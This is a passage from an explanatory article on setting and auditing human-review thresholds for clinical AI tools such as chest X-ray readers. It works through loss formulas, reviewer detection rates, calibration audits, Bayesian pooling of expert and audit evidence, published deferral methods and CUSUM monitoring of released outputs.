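Setting L equal to M is convenient but often unrealistic. If a tool calls a chest X-ray normal, releasing an error means missing an abnormality, while changing a correct answer to a wrong one means a needless follow-up. If the tool calls the X-ray abnormal, these harms are reversed.

Yu and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the river is safe needs review when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a prediction that the river is too warm needs review only when that chance is above 33%.

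For the chest X-ray department, suppose a review costs 2 units, a needless follow-up 50 and a missed abnormality 1,000. At 45 seconds per review, that makes a needless follow-up as bad as losing 19 minutes of a radiologist's time, and a miss as bad as losing a little over six hours. With the stronger reviewer, the thresholds are

"normal": (0.8 × 1,000 − 2)/(0.8 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 50) = 0.996

"abnormal": (0.8 × 50 − 2)/(0.8 × 50 + 0.03 × 1,000) = 0.543

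At Frimley, only 36% of the flagged films were abnormal, so a radiologist should read all of those. Of the 110 films that scored between 0.15 and 0.5, 98.2% were normal, which is below the 99.6% threshold, so a radiologist should read those too. The other 238 films scored below 0.15 and all were normal, which suggests leaving them unread. However, this result is compatible with a true proportion of normal films as low as 98.7%, so the department would still need an expert's estimate for this group, or many more films.

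### Who can supply each number

**The probability p** should be calibrated, whether it comes from an expert or the tool. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Small errors near the threshold do little damage, though, because the loss from a wrong decision grows with the gap between the two options (*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, 2023). Sending an output to our weaker reviewer by mistake wastes 0.8 units if p is 0.92 and 3.9 units if p is 0.98.

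When errors are very harmful, the threshold is at a low value of p, where p is hardest to estimate. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the tool's errors, and it ranked them slightly better than the tool's own confidence did (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869). Yet using it led to a higher cost, 0.567 units a day compared with 0.416. The decision often depended on whether the risk of error was above or below 1%, and the model had only 1,195 days of data to learn this from. Experts would probably find such small risks just as hard to judge.

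The reviewer's rates d and f should come from behaviour, because stated trust and expected learning are poor guides to either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (d = 0.48) and changed 68 of 1,314 right ones to wrong ones (f = 0.05). With L = M = 100 and c = 2, these rates give a threshold of 0.864.

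The radiologists corrected 49% of false alarms but only 38% of missed cancers (20 of 52), a difference that matters for safety and that the average doesn't show. These figures combine AI and human first readings. The odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so d for AI readings alone was probably above 0.48.

Detection also varies with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%. Without a wrong suggestion, both groups were right about 80% of the time. If f is 0.03, the thresholds for these two groups are 0.78 and 0.90. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build the radiologists' confidence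 in the system, which may have made later errors harder to catch. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, however, false findings from an AI did not affect how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable.

Neither rate is fixed. Reviewers may tire or get used to a tool, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the deferral rule to a reviewer whose reliability changes over time. Reviewers also catch more errors when they spend longer on each output. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI model reviewing other AI drafts caught 32% of errors when it could look up one item and all of them when it could look up nine. If each lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, one lookup is worthwhile once 1.6% of drafts are wrong (3/(0.32 × 600)), while doing all nine is worthwhile only from 4.5%. A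 hospital might likewise choose between a glance and a full reading, with separate values of c and d for each.

**The harms L and M** are value judgements, so they should come from clinicians and patients through questions about harm ratios. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability and working out what the ratio would have to be, which avoids putting a number on each harm. For a patient with a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, undertreatment would have to be at least 16 times as bad as overtreatment to justify antibiotics (0.94/0.06). For an output with a 6% chance of being wrong, the organisers could similarly ask whether leaving an error unreviewed is at least 16 times as bad as a needless review. If the reviewer might miss errors, "leaving an error unreviewed" has to mean losing the chance that the reviewer would have caught it.

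**The cost c** depends partly on review time, which the department can measure, but a radiologist's 45-second review has a higher cost when other patients are waiting. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each review lengthens the queue and raises the cost of the next one, so fewer drafts get checked as congestion grows. A department should therefore have a lower threshold when it has a backlog than when its queue is empty. If it can do only a fixed number of reviews, Yu and colleagues show that it should choose the outputs with the largest expected saving, which in our notation is (1 − p)dL − pfM − c.

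### Which number matters most

Starting from the stronger reviewer's threshold of 0.940, halving or doubling one input at a time gives:

| Input | Starting value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate d | 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.951 (at the maximum, d = 1) |
| Harm of a released error L | 100 | 0.884 | 0.969 |
| Chance of spoiling a right output f | 0.03 | 0.957 | 0.907 |
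| Harm of spoiling a right output M | 100 | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| Cost of review c | 2 | 0.952 | 0.916 |

Halving d or L moves the threshold most. Both have the same effect because they appear in the formula only as a product. L is probably less certain than d, given the fivefold range in the middle half of the Cleveland physicians' answers about blood clots. Raising L from 40 to 200 raises the threshold from 0.857 to 0.969.

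The result is different when d and f change by the same number of percentage points. A five-point fall in d, from 0.80 to 0.75, lowers the threshold only to 0.936, while a five-point rise in f, from 0.03 to 0.08, lowers it to 0.886. Near the threshold there are about 16 right outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer who spoils one more right output in 100 has to catch 16 more wrong outputs in 100 to make up for it. Studies of automation bias concentrate on missed errors, but a hospital that guesses at f could easily get the threshold wrong.

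### When reviewers overstate their vigilance

Suppose reviewers say they catch 95% of wrong outputs but actually catch 50%, and f is 0.03. The hospital would then set the threshold at 0.949 instead of 0.906 and send reviewers some outputs that aren't worth reviewing. At p = 0.92, reviewing 1,000 outputs would result in 8,760 units of total harm, compared with 8,000 if the hospital released them all unread.

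The false reassurance is worse than the wasted time. The hospital would expect four of the 80 errors to get past the reviewers, but 40 would. A committee that relied on the reviewers' own figure might approve a tool it would otherwise reject.

Clinicians' opinions of a tool can easily give this impression. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, yet 13 to 15 of them did not handle the errors properly, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. Nobody seems to have asked them how many errors they would catch, so this isn't direct evidence that they overstated their vigilance. But a hospital that based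 d on their view of the drafts' safety would have set it much too high.

Overstated vigilance also lowers estimates of p. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs, 44% of those using AI to write notes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of those notes. These figures exclude the errors they missed. A GP who finds errors in 20% of notes and believes they catch 95% of the notes with errors will conclude that 21% of notes contain an error. If they actually catch half, the figure is 40%.

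Careful review can catch most errors. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a detection rate of about 88% if the reviewers introduced no errors of their own. It also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, six times as long as the radiologist spends on a film.

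### When review doesn't pay but the tool isn't good enough

At p = 0.92, releasing every output is better under the formula than using the weaker reviewer, but 80 patients in 1,000 would still get a wrong result. The formula only compares review with no review, so a hospital needs a separate test of whether the tool is fit for use.

One such test is a limit on the share of outputs that are wrong after any review, which is (1 − p)(1 − d) + pf for reviewed outputs. Suppose the limit is 5%. With the stronger reviewer, any tool that is right at least 88.2% of the time meets the limit. The weaker reviewer can't bring any tool within the limit that doesn't already meet it. A tool that is right 95% of the time meets the limit without review, but review by the weaker reviewer would raise its error rate to 5.35%.

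*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a stricter version, in which the organisation sets a maximum rate for each critical kind of error in advance. The upper confidence limit on each measured rate must fall below its maximum. If no review threshold meets this condition for every kind of error, the tool doesn't qualify for automatic use, and nobody may relax the maximums after seeing the results. For a chest X-ray tool, a separate maximum for missed cancers would prevent good performance on normal films from hiding those misses.

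As a third option, the hospital can ignore the tool and have a clinician do the work from scratch. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, describe a similar three-way choice about an imperfect diagnostic test. The doctor withholds treatment if disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and tests only if the probability is in between.

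Suppose an unaided report takes 75 seconds (3.3 units) and is wrong 5% of the time, for an expected harm of 8.3 units. With the stronger reviewer, the hospital should release outputs with p above 0.940, review those between 0.804 and 0.940, and start again on those below 0.804. With only the weaker reviewer and p = 0.92, the expected harm is 8.0 units for releasing the output, 8.3 for starting again and 8.8 for reviewing. Starting again is only slightly worse than releasing everything, and it cuts the number of wrong results from 80 to 50 per 1,000. A committee that prefers to start again may have set L too low, since starting again becomes the best option once L is above about 111.

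### How accurate must the tool be?

A hospital might prefer to set a minimum accuracy before it installs a tool. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, published in August, calculates one by simulation. The model assumes that

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

so a nurse makes a mistake only by following the tool when it is wrong. Reliance depends on the tool's accuracy A, the nurse's experience E (in tens of years) and the complexity of the task C (from 0 to 1):

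reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

For a novice on a highly complex task, E = 0 and C = 1, so reliance is 0.671 + 0.301A. At an accuracy of 0.894, reliance is 0.940 and the error rate is 0.940 × 0.106, just under 10%. Tajima gives these minimum accuracies for three error limits:

| Nurse and task | Under 5% error | Under 10% error | Under 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, high complexity | 0.949 | 0.894 | 0.779 |
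| Ten years' experience, high complexity | 0.942 | 0.879 | 0.740 |
| Ten years' experience, low complexity | 0.909 | 0.806 | 0.539 |

The figure of 0.894 depends little on the behavioural data. If someone followed the tool every time, it would need an accuracy of 0.90 to keep their error within 10%, and novices in the model follow it 94% of the time. Tajima's 95% interval for the figure, 0.877 to 0.898, is narrow for the same reason.

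The data come from experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Lu and Yin, in which lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Tajima fitted the baseline and the effect of accuracy to nine averages from three of those experiments. The fitted effect of 0.201 is larger than the effect in any one of the three (0.023, 0.037 and 0.158), so much of it must reflect differences between the experiments rather than people's response to accuracy. Most of the averages are also agreement fractions, which overstate reliance.

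Tajima chose the sizes of the other four coefficients on theoretical grounds, without data. Two of them make novices and people with complex tasks rely more on the tool. Reversing the sign of the complexity coefficient still left the 10% threshold for novices on complex tasks between 0.805 and 0.900. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and puts more weight on their order than on their values, but the order largely follows from the chosen signs.

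The main model also assumes that nurses never err when they reject the tool's advice. Tajima relaxes this in a joint model, where R is reliance and h is the nurse's accuracy when working alone:

error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − h)

For novices on complex tasks, lowering h from 1 to 0.6 raises the minimum accuracy for 10% error only from 0.894 to 0.917, because they rarely use their own judgement. Experienced nurses on simple tasks use their own judgement much more often, and if h is 0.7 or lower, no tool is accurate enough to keep their error under 10%. This is partly a product of the model's assumptions, under which these nurses rely on their own judgement 43% of the time even when the tool is always right.

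When used with the review formula, the joint model also assumes a detection rate of d = (1 − R)h, because a nurse catches an error only by setting the tool aside and then getting the answer right. Novices on complex tasks would catch at most 6% of errors at an accuracy of 0.894. With L = 100, such a check saves about 0.6 units per output, less than the 2 units it costs.

That rate is so low because the nurses in the model reject right and wrong advice equally often, whereas the clinicians in Berger and colleagues' data were somewhat better at telling them apart. Tajima tests a variant in which people follow wrong advice less often. If novices on complex tasks followed wrong advice half as often as the main model assumes, and were right whenever they rejected it, an accuracy of only 0.779 would be enough to keep their error rate under 10%. How often people follow wrong advice affects the result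 far more than the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients does, and the hospital would have to measure it in its own staff.

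## Testing and revising the threshold with local data

A tool's score can be read as a probability only after someone has checked it against local results, as the Frimley films showed. A hospital can do this by sorting past outputs into score bands, checking a random sample from each band and counting how many were right.

Suppose a hospital checks 200 outputs from each of three bands:

| Tool's confidence | Average confidence | Right, out of 200 | Share right | 95% interval |
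|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 0.995 | 194 | 97% | 93.6% to 98.6% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.97 | 186 | 93% | 88.6% to 95.8% |
| Below 0.95 | 0.85 | 164 | 82% | 76.1% to 86.7% |

With the stronger reviewer from the worked example, the review threshold is 0.940. A hospital that trusted the tool's stated confidence would release the middle band without review, but only 93% of those outputs were correct, so a reviewer should see them. The scores are still useful for ranking outputs, since the higher bands contain fewer errors.

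The organisers should fix the bands before they see the results, or they may draw the boundaries in a way that makes the tool look better than it is. Most of the outputs they check should come from bands near the threshold, because it takes fewer than 200 outputs to show that the bottom band needs review.

The audit needs a better standard of truth than an ordinary review, such as two radiologists who read each film without seeing the tool's answer. Suppose the stronger reviewer had audited the middle band alone and reported 14 errors in 200. This reviewer catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 3% of right ones, so about ten wrong outputs would produce 14 reports, eight real and six mistaken. The tool's accuracy would then be about 95%, above the threshold, although the audit appeared to show 93%.

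Some scores don't divide into useful bands. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, asked a small language model to estimate the probability that it had enough evidence for a diagnosis. The estimate was 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of the 551 acute-care cases. A hospital that wanted 98% of released diagnoses to be right could have released anywhere from 40% to 60% of cases, depending on how it broke ties between equal scores.

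### Combining the panel's estimate with an audit

The middle band is close enough to the threshold for expert opinion to matter. Suppose that before the audit a panel estimated that 95% of these outputs were right, and was as sure as someone who had checked 40 cases and found 38 right. Its estimate is then a Beta distribution with a = 38 and b = 2, or Beta(38, 2). To combine it with the audit, the analyst adds the right outputs to a and the wrong ones to b:

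Beta(38 + 186, 2 + 14) = Beta(224, 16)

mean = 224/240 = 0.933

The hospital should release these outputs if it has only the panel's estimate, but the audit results change the decision to review. There is still about a 36% chance that the true accuracy is above 0.940, but the decision depends only on the mean because the expected harms of release and review are both linear in accuracy. Review saves about 0.5 units per output on average, equivalent to 12 seconds of a radiologist's time.

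The result depends on how many cases the panel's opinion is worth:

| Weight given to the panel | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cases | 0.930 | Review |
| 40 cases | 0.933 | Review |
| 100 cases | 0.937 | Review |
| 200 cases | 0.940 | Either |
| 400 cases | 0.943 | Release |

The panel's 95% is one point above the threshold and the audit's 93% is one point below it, so release would be justified only if the panel's opinion deserved more weight than the 200 outputs checked in the audit.

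The panel's estimate should probably count for fewer than 40 cases. That figure comes from the width of the panel's range, and experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If the range should have been twice as wide, the variance should have been four times as large, and the estimate should count for only about nine cases. An analyst also can't add up the weights of several experts as if each had seen different evidence. Six radiologists who have read the same manufacturer's brochure together know little more about the tool than one does. If the experts have already seen the audit, adding it to their estimate counts it twice.

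Before combining the panel's judgement with the audit, the analyst should check that they are compatible. This panel would have expected about 10 errors in 200, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 14 is unsurprising. If the audit had found 40, the formula would still give an answer (0.825), but it would be averaging the audit with an opinion that the audit had shown to be badly wrong. The hospital would do better to rely on the audit and find out what the panel had assumed. The panel may have been thinking of healthier patients.

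A larger audit would settle the question, but it might not be worth the effort, because decisions close to the threshold are hard to get right and mistakes about them lose little. To estimate an accuracy near 0.94 to within one percentage point, a hospital has to check about 2,200 outputs, which takes 27 hours at 45 seconds each. At 2 units per check, the total is 4,400 units. Review saves only 0.5 units per output here, so even if the larger audit changed the decision, the hospital would need to process more than 8,000 outputs in this band to recover those units.

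### When an audit finds no errors

An audit with no errors doesn't show that a tool makes none. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives roughly

e = 3/n

If an audit of n films finds no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in at least 95% of such audits. For the 238 Frimley films that scored below 0.15, the limit is 3/238, or 1.3%. To show that such films meet the 0.996 threshold for "normal" verdicts, the department would need to audit 750 of them without finding an error (3/0.004).

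Experts matter more here than in the previous example, because an audit without errors adds nothing to b. Suppose one panel estimates that 99.5% of low-scoring films are normal and another says 98%, and each opinion is worth 100 cases:

- First panel: Beta(99.5 + 238, 0.5), with a mean of 0.9985
- Second panel: Beta(98 + 238, 2), with a mean of 0.994

The department would release the films if it followed the first panel's advice and review them if it followed the second's, although the evidence from 238 clean films is the same for both panels.

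By the rule of three, the films fail with either panel. The mean is the right figure for minimising expected harm, provided the panel's estimate is sound. Using an upper limit on errors instead requires evidence that the tool is accurate enough, which seems wiser if the panel may be optimistic or if a mistake would be hard to reverse. A hospital should choose between these standards before it sees the audit.

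### Fitting the threshold to past cases

With enough past cases, a hospital can estimate the best threshold directly instead of asking experts about accuracy. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is a well-known example. For each past case, it needs the tool's confidence score for the presence of disease, a clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It uses these to learn at which scores clinicians are right more often than the tool. It typically accepts the tool's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

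*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the details. The simplest way to fit a threshold is to try many and keep the one that would have worked best on past cases. With few cases, however, many thresholds fit the past equally well but may perform very differently on new patients. CoDoC therefore first estimates a smooth curve for how often the tool and the clinicians are right at each score. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets but helped with a small one.

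Dvijotham and Cemgil report that CoDoC reduced false positives in UK breast screening by 25% without missing more cancers. The results table in the earlier paper suggests a smaller reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer. Either reduction would be valuable, particularly as human readings per case also fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

The main constraint is the number of diseased cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil say a few hundred examples are typically enough, but the UK system used 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers, for fitting and for choosing between versions. About 1.6% of the women in the UK screening test set had cancer, so 300 typical cases would include about five cancers. At Frimley's base rate of 12%, 300 films would include about 36 abnormal ones.

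Fitting can also show that sending cases to clinicians does not help. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial tools that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, and it improved three. For the other two, the best rule the researchers could find using the confidence score did hardly better than the tool alone, even when fitted to the test cases themselves. Radiologists were markedly less accurate than these two tools, and the scores did not identify enough cases where a radiologist would do better.

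A person still has to choose how to trade missed disease against false alarms. CoDoC has a setting for this, λ, between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, and a share π of patients have the disease, the right setting is

λ = rπ/(rπ + 1 − π)

With r = 20 and π = 0.016, λ is about 0.25. A seemingly neutral setting of 0.5 would treat each missed cancer as being as bad as about 61 false alarms. A hospital would ask clinicians and patients for the harm ratio r. Dvijotham and colleagues instead used existing practice as their benchmark and tried to improve either sensitivity or specificity without making the other worse.

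CoDoC's results don't transfer directly to a department whose reviewers see the tool's answer. The clinicians in these simulations had read the images as usual, without the tool, so they could not over-rely on it. Their readings therefore correspond to those of a reviewer who ignores the tool and starts again. The data were also all historical, and the researchers had not tested CoDoC in a working clinic.

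### How many cases to send to a doctor

Sending more cases to doctors than the best threshold requires can make results worse, even though it might seem safe. Konuk, Welch and colleagues found this in 2024 in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries, and about 14 doctors assessed each examination. The AI decided the cases it was most certain about, and doctors decided the rest.

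Doctors did better than the AI on cases where it was uncertain, so sending them those cases reduced errors. Beyond a certain point, the AI was more likely than a doctor to get each extra case right, so errors rose again. A weaker reviewer should see fewer outputs for the same reason, but here the researchers could observe the turning point instead of calculating it.

Performance peaked when the AI decided 60% of cases with one method of measuring its certainty, and 95% with another. Part of that difference may be chance, because the main test had only 278 patients and the researchers found the peaks using the test results themselves. For hospitals or ultrasound machines not represented in the AI's training data, the best balance required more work from doctors. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on one set of patients may not suit another, and recommend collecting new data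 at each site.

### Accepting outputs only with statistical proof

Qiu and colleagues' preprint from November 2026 takes the burden-of-proof approach. Their system interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then looks at the evidence without seeing the diagnosis and scores whether there is enough to support one. The hospital ranks 120 to 300 of its own cases by this score and sets the cut-off so that half would pass. If c of the m cases that pass have the right diagnosis, and s = c/m, the lower limit on the true share is

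[s + z²/2m − z√(s(1 − s)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

This is the Wilson lower bound, and z = 1.645 gives 95% confidence. The system may release diagnoses only if the bound is at least 95%. Otherwise, the hospital can run the model five times on each case and rank cases by how well the answers agree. If this ranking also fails, clinicians review every case.

With 300 local cases, 150 pass the cut-off, and the test allows at most three of those to be wrong. This means 98% of the sample must be right to certify a true share of 95%. In our own audit, 194 of 200 outputs in the top band were right, which gives a lower bound of 94.3%. That is just above the review threshold of 0.940 but below Qiu and colleagues' target, so the hospital would release the band under the first rule and review it under the second.

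With no errors, 52 released cases are enough under the Wilson formula. The rule of three would require 60. The Wilson formula requires fewer because it is an approximation and is slightly lenient here. A tool that is right exactly 95% of the time would get all 52 cases right about 7% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

Qiu and colleagues tested the procedure by repeatedly splitting each set of cases into one part for certification and another for checking the result:

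| Cases | Right among the top half | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 98.9% | One run certified in 98% of splits |
| Four causes of acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | One run certified in 17.5% of splits; most of the rest needed five runs |
| Liver cancers | 98.9% | One run certified in 28% of splits |
| Mixed specialties | 55.5% | Never certified, even with a target of 90% |

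The liver result shows how much sample size matters. The share of correct diagnoses was as high as for the acute conditions, but only about 60 cases passed the cut-off in each split, so one error was enough to fail the test. The high share also depended on radiologists' written conclusions. It fell to 94.5% without them and to 84.6% without any imaging reports. A hospital where radiologists' conclusions arrive late would need to certify the system on the records available when it makes its diagnosis.

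These results call for caution for two reasons. In most of the tests, a language model judged whether the diagnoses were right, and its verdicts matched a second model's in 99.5% of the acute cases but in no more than 90% of the mixed ones. Certification also counts every wrong diagnosis equally, so a system could pass even if its few errors were on the most dangerous diseases.

The statistical test also doesn't justify the choice of 95% as the target. When Qiu and colleagues raised it to 98%, the procedure sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of splits for both the acute conditions and abdominal pain. At that target, a single error among 150 released cases would fail the test. A hospital that wants a higher target therefore needs more checked cases, and it should base that choice on how much harm an error would cause.

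The methods differ in what a hospital has to collect and what people still decide:

| Method | Needed for each past case | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and audit | The right answer; separate tests of reviewers | The harms, and the weight given to the panel |
| CoDoC | Tool's score, clinician's reading, right answer | The balance between misses and false alarms |
| Konuk and colleagues | Tool's certainty, doctors' readings, right answer | Which measure of performance to maximise |
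| Qiu and colleagues | Tool's score, right answer | The share to release, the target and the level of confidence |

### A cut-off in routine use

Cervical screening has had a similar cut-off since the 1990s. The AutoPap machine examines Pap smears, which are slides of cells from the cervix. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* describes how it labels the slides least likely to be abnormal "no further review" and ranks the others into five groups for people to examine.

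The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval text, as reproduced in the device database beudamed, limits this sorting. The machine identifies up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review, and at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated high-risk. PubAnnotation's copy of a later approval, which extended the machine's use to slides prepared in a different way, gives the same two percentages.

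FDA's records show that it first approved AutoPap, made by NeoPath, in 1995 for quality control. In September 1996, an advisory panel rejected the company's proposal to leave some slides unread (The Gray Sheet, *In Brief*). NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides, and the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions (The Gray Sheet, *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*). FDA approved this use in 1998 (*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). The final limits therefore came from a regulator's decision on a manufacturer's application, with outside experts judging the evidence.

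That evidence came from comparing AutoPap with existing practice. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms. With such a comparison, a regulator can approve a tool without first deciding what error rate is acceptable.

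A 25% limit, though, applies to the share of slides released, not to the probability of error. If abnormal slides become more common and a laboratory keeps releasing the same share, the released slides will probably include more abnormal ones. Excluding high-risk slides reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A hospital that copies such a rule for an AI tool should still audit the outputs it releases.

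Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. This includes being able to understand the systems' limits, watch for over-reliance and override them. The article does not set an error rate or a share of outputs to review.

### Auditing the outputs that nobody reviews

Since mistakes in released outputs don't appear in the review records, the hospital should send a random sample of those outputs to a reviewer. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about AI models that check clinical notes, argue that asking clinicians to settle the cases a checker flags as uncertain cannot replace random review, because the checker won't flag errors it fails to detect. They also recommend reviewing a sample of cases where the checker and the clinician agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Reviewers should not know the checker's result. The hospital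 should analyse any extra checks on high-risk cases separately, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

Another AI model may help a hospital find errors during the audit, but the hospital shouldn't use that model's error count to set the threshold unless clinicians have checked a random sample of its verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial note-writing tools in which changing only the AI checker's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another study they cite, AI checkers were little better than chance at detecting that a fact had been removed from a note.

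Suppose a department audits 20 released outputs a week from the top band, where 3% were wrong, and wants to know quickly if the error rate rises to 8%. Weekly percentages are too erratic to help, since one error in 20 is already 5%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence instead. Each audited output changes a running total by the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at the higher error rate:

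- wrong output: ln(0.08/0.03) = +0.98
- right output: ln(0.92/0.97) = −0.053

The total never goes below zero, and the department investigates when the total reaches a limit, say 3. Reaching that limit takes at least four errors close together, because about 19 right outputs cancel each wrong one. If the error rate rose to 8%, the chart would signal after an average of about 85 audited outputs, or a little over four weeks. If the rate stayed at 3%, there would be a false alarm about once every 1,300 outputs, or every 15 months. A lower limit would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms.

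Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI checker, and re-running the checker on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged. The same test works for a diagnostic tool. If its answers on old films change, somebody has changed the tool. Old films can't show how well the tool handles this month's patients, so the hospital needs both the charts and the re-runs.

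### Planting errors to test reviewers

To measure the detection rate, the hospital can slip outputs it knows are wrong into the review queue. Real past mistakes work best, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. The films should come from old cases, so that a missed error can't affect a patient's care.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 67% to 89%, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0.929 to 0.946. The combined estimate for the middle band, 0.933, falls within that range, so the decision to review it could still be wrong.

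The hospital should also measure how often reviewers wrongly change correct outputs. If they change six out of 200, the rate is 3%, with an interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. With a detection rate of 80%, the threshold could then be anywhere from 0.903 to 0.958. This range is wider than the one from the planted errors, and correct outputs are much easier to collect.

Planted errors should be rare. Reviewers who see them often may become more suspicious, catching more errors but also wrongly changing more correct outputs. At one per working day, planting 50 errors takes ten weeks. Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. Managers would be wise to report results for the group rather than for each reviewer, because reviewers who fear for their jobs may start changing outputs just to be safe.

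### When to ask the experts again

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest three triggers for a review of an AI checker: a monitoring chart crosses its limit, a known failure reappears, or somebody reports serious harm. These suit other clinical tools too. A hospital should also act on changes it knows about in advance, but it rarely needs to repeat the whole elicitation:

| What has changed | What to do |
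|---|---|
| New version of the tool, new scanner or different patients | Ask again about accuracy, and start a new audit |
| New reviewers or a new screen layout | Repeat the planted-error test |
| Longer queue | Recalculate the cost of a review |
| New treatment, or new evidence about harm to patients | Ask clinicians and patients for new harm ratios |
| Audit result far outside the panel's range | Ask the panel for its reasons |

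After an update, the old audit is still useful evidence, but it tested a slightly different tool, so experts can judge how much weight to give it. Suppose the maker updates the tool in our example, and the hospital checks 100 new outputs from the middle band and finds five errors. If the old audit keeps its full weight, the combined estimate is (224 + 95)/(240 + 100) = 0.938, and the hospital should continue to review these outputs. If the experts think the update was substantial and give the old audit only a quarter of its weight, the estimate is (56 + 95)/(60 + 100) = 0.944, and the hospital should release them. The organisers should get the experts' judgement of the weight before anyone sees the new results.
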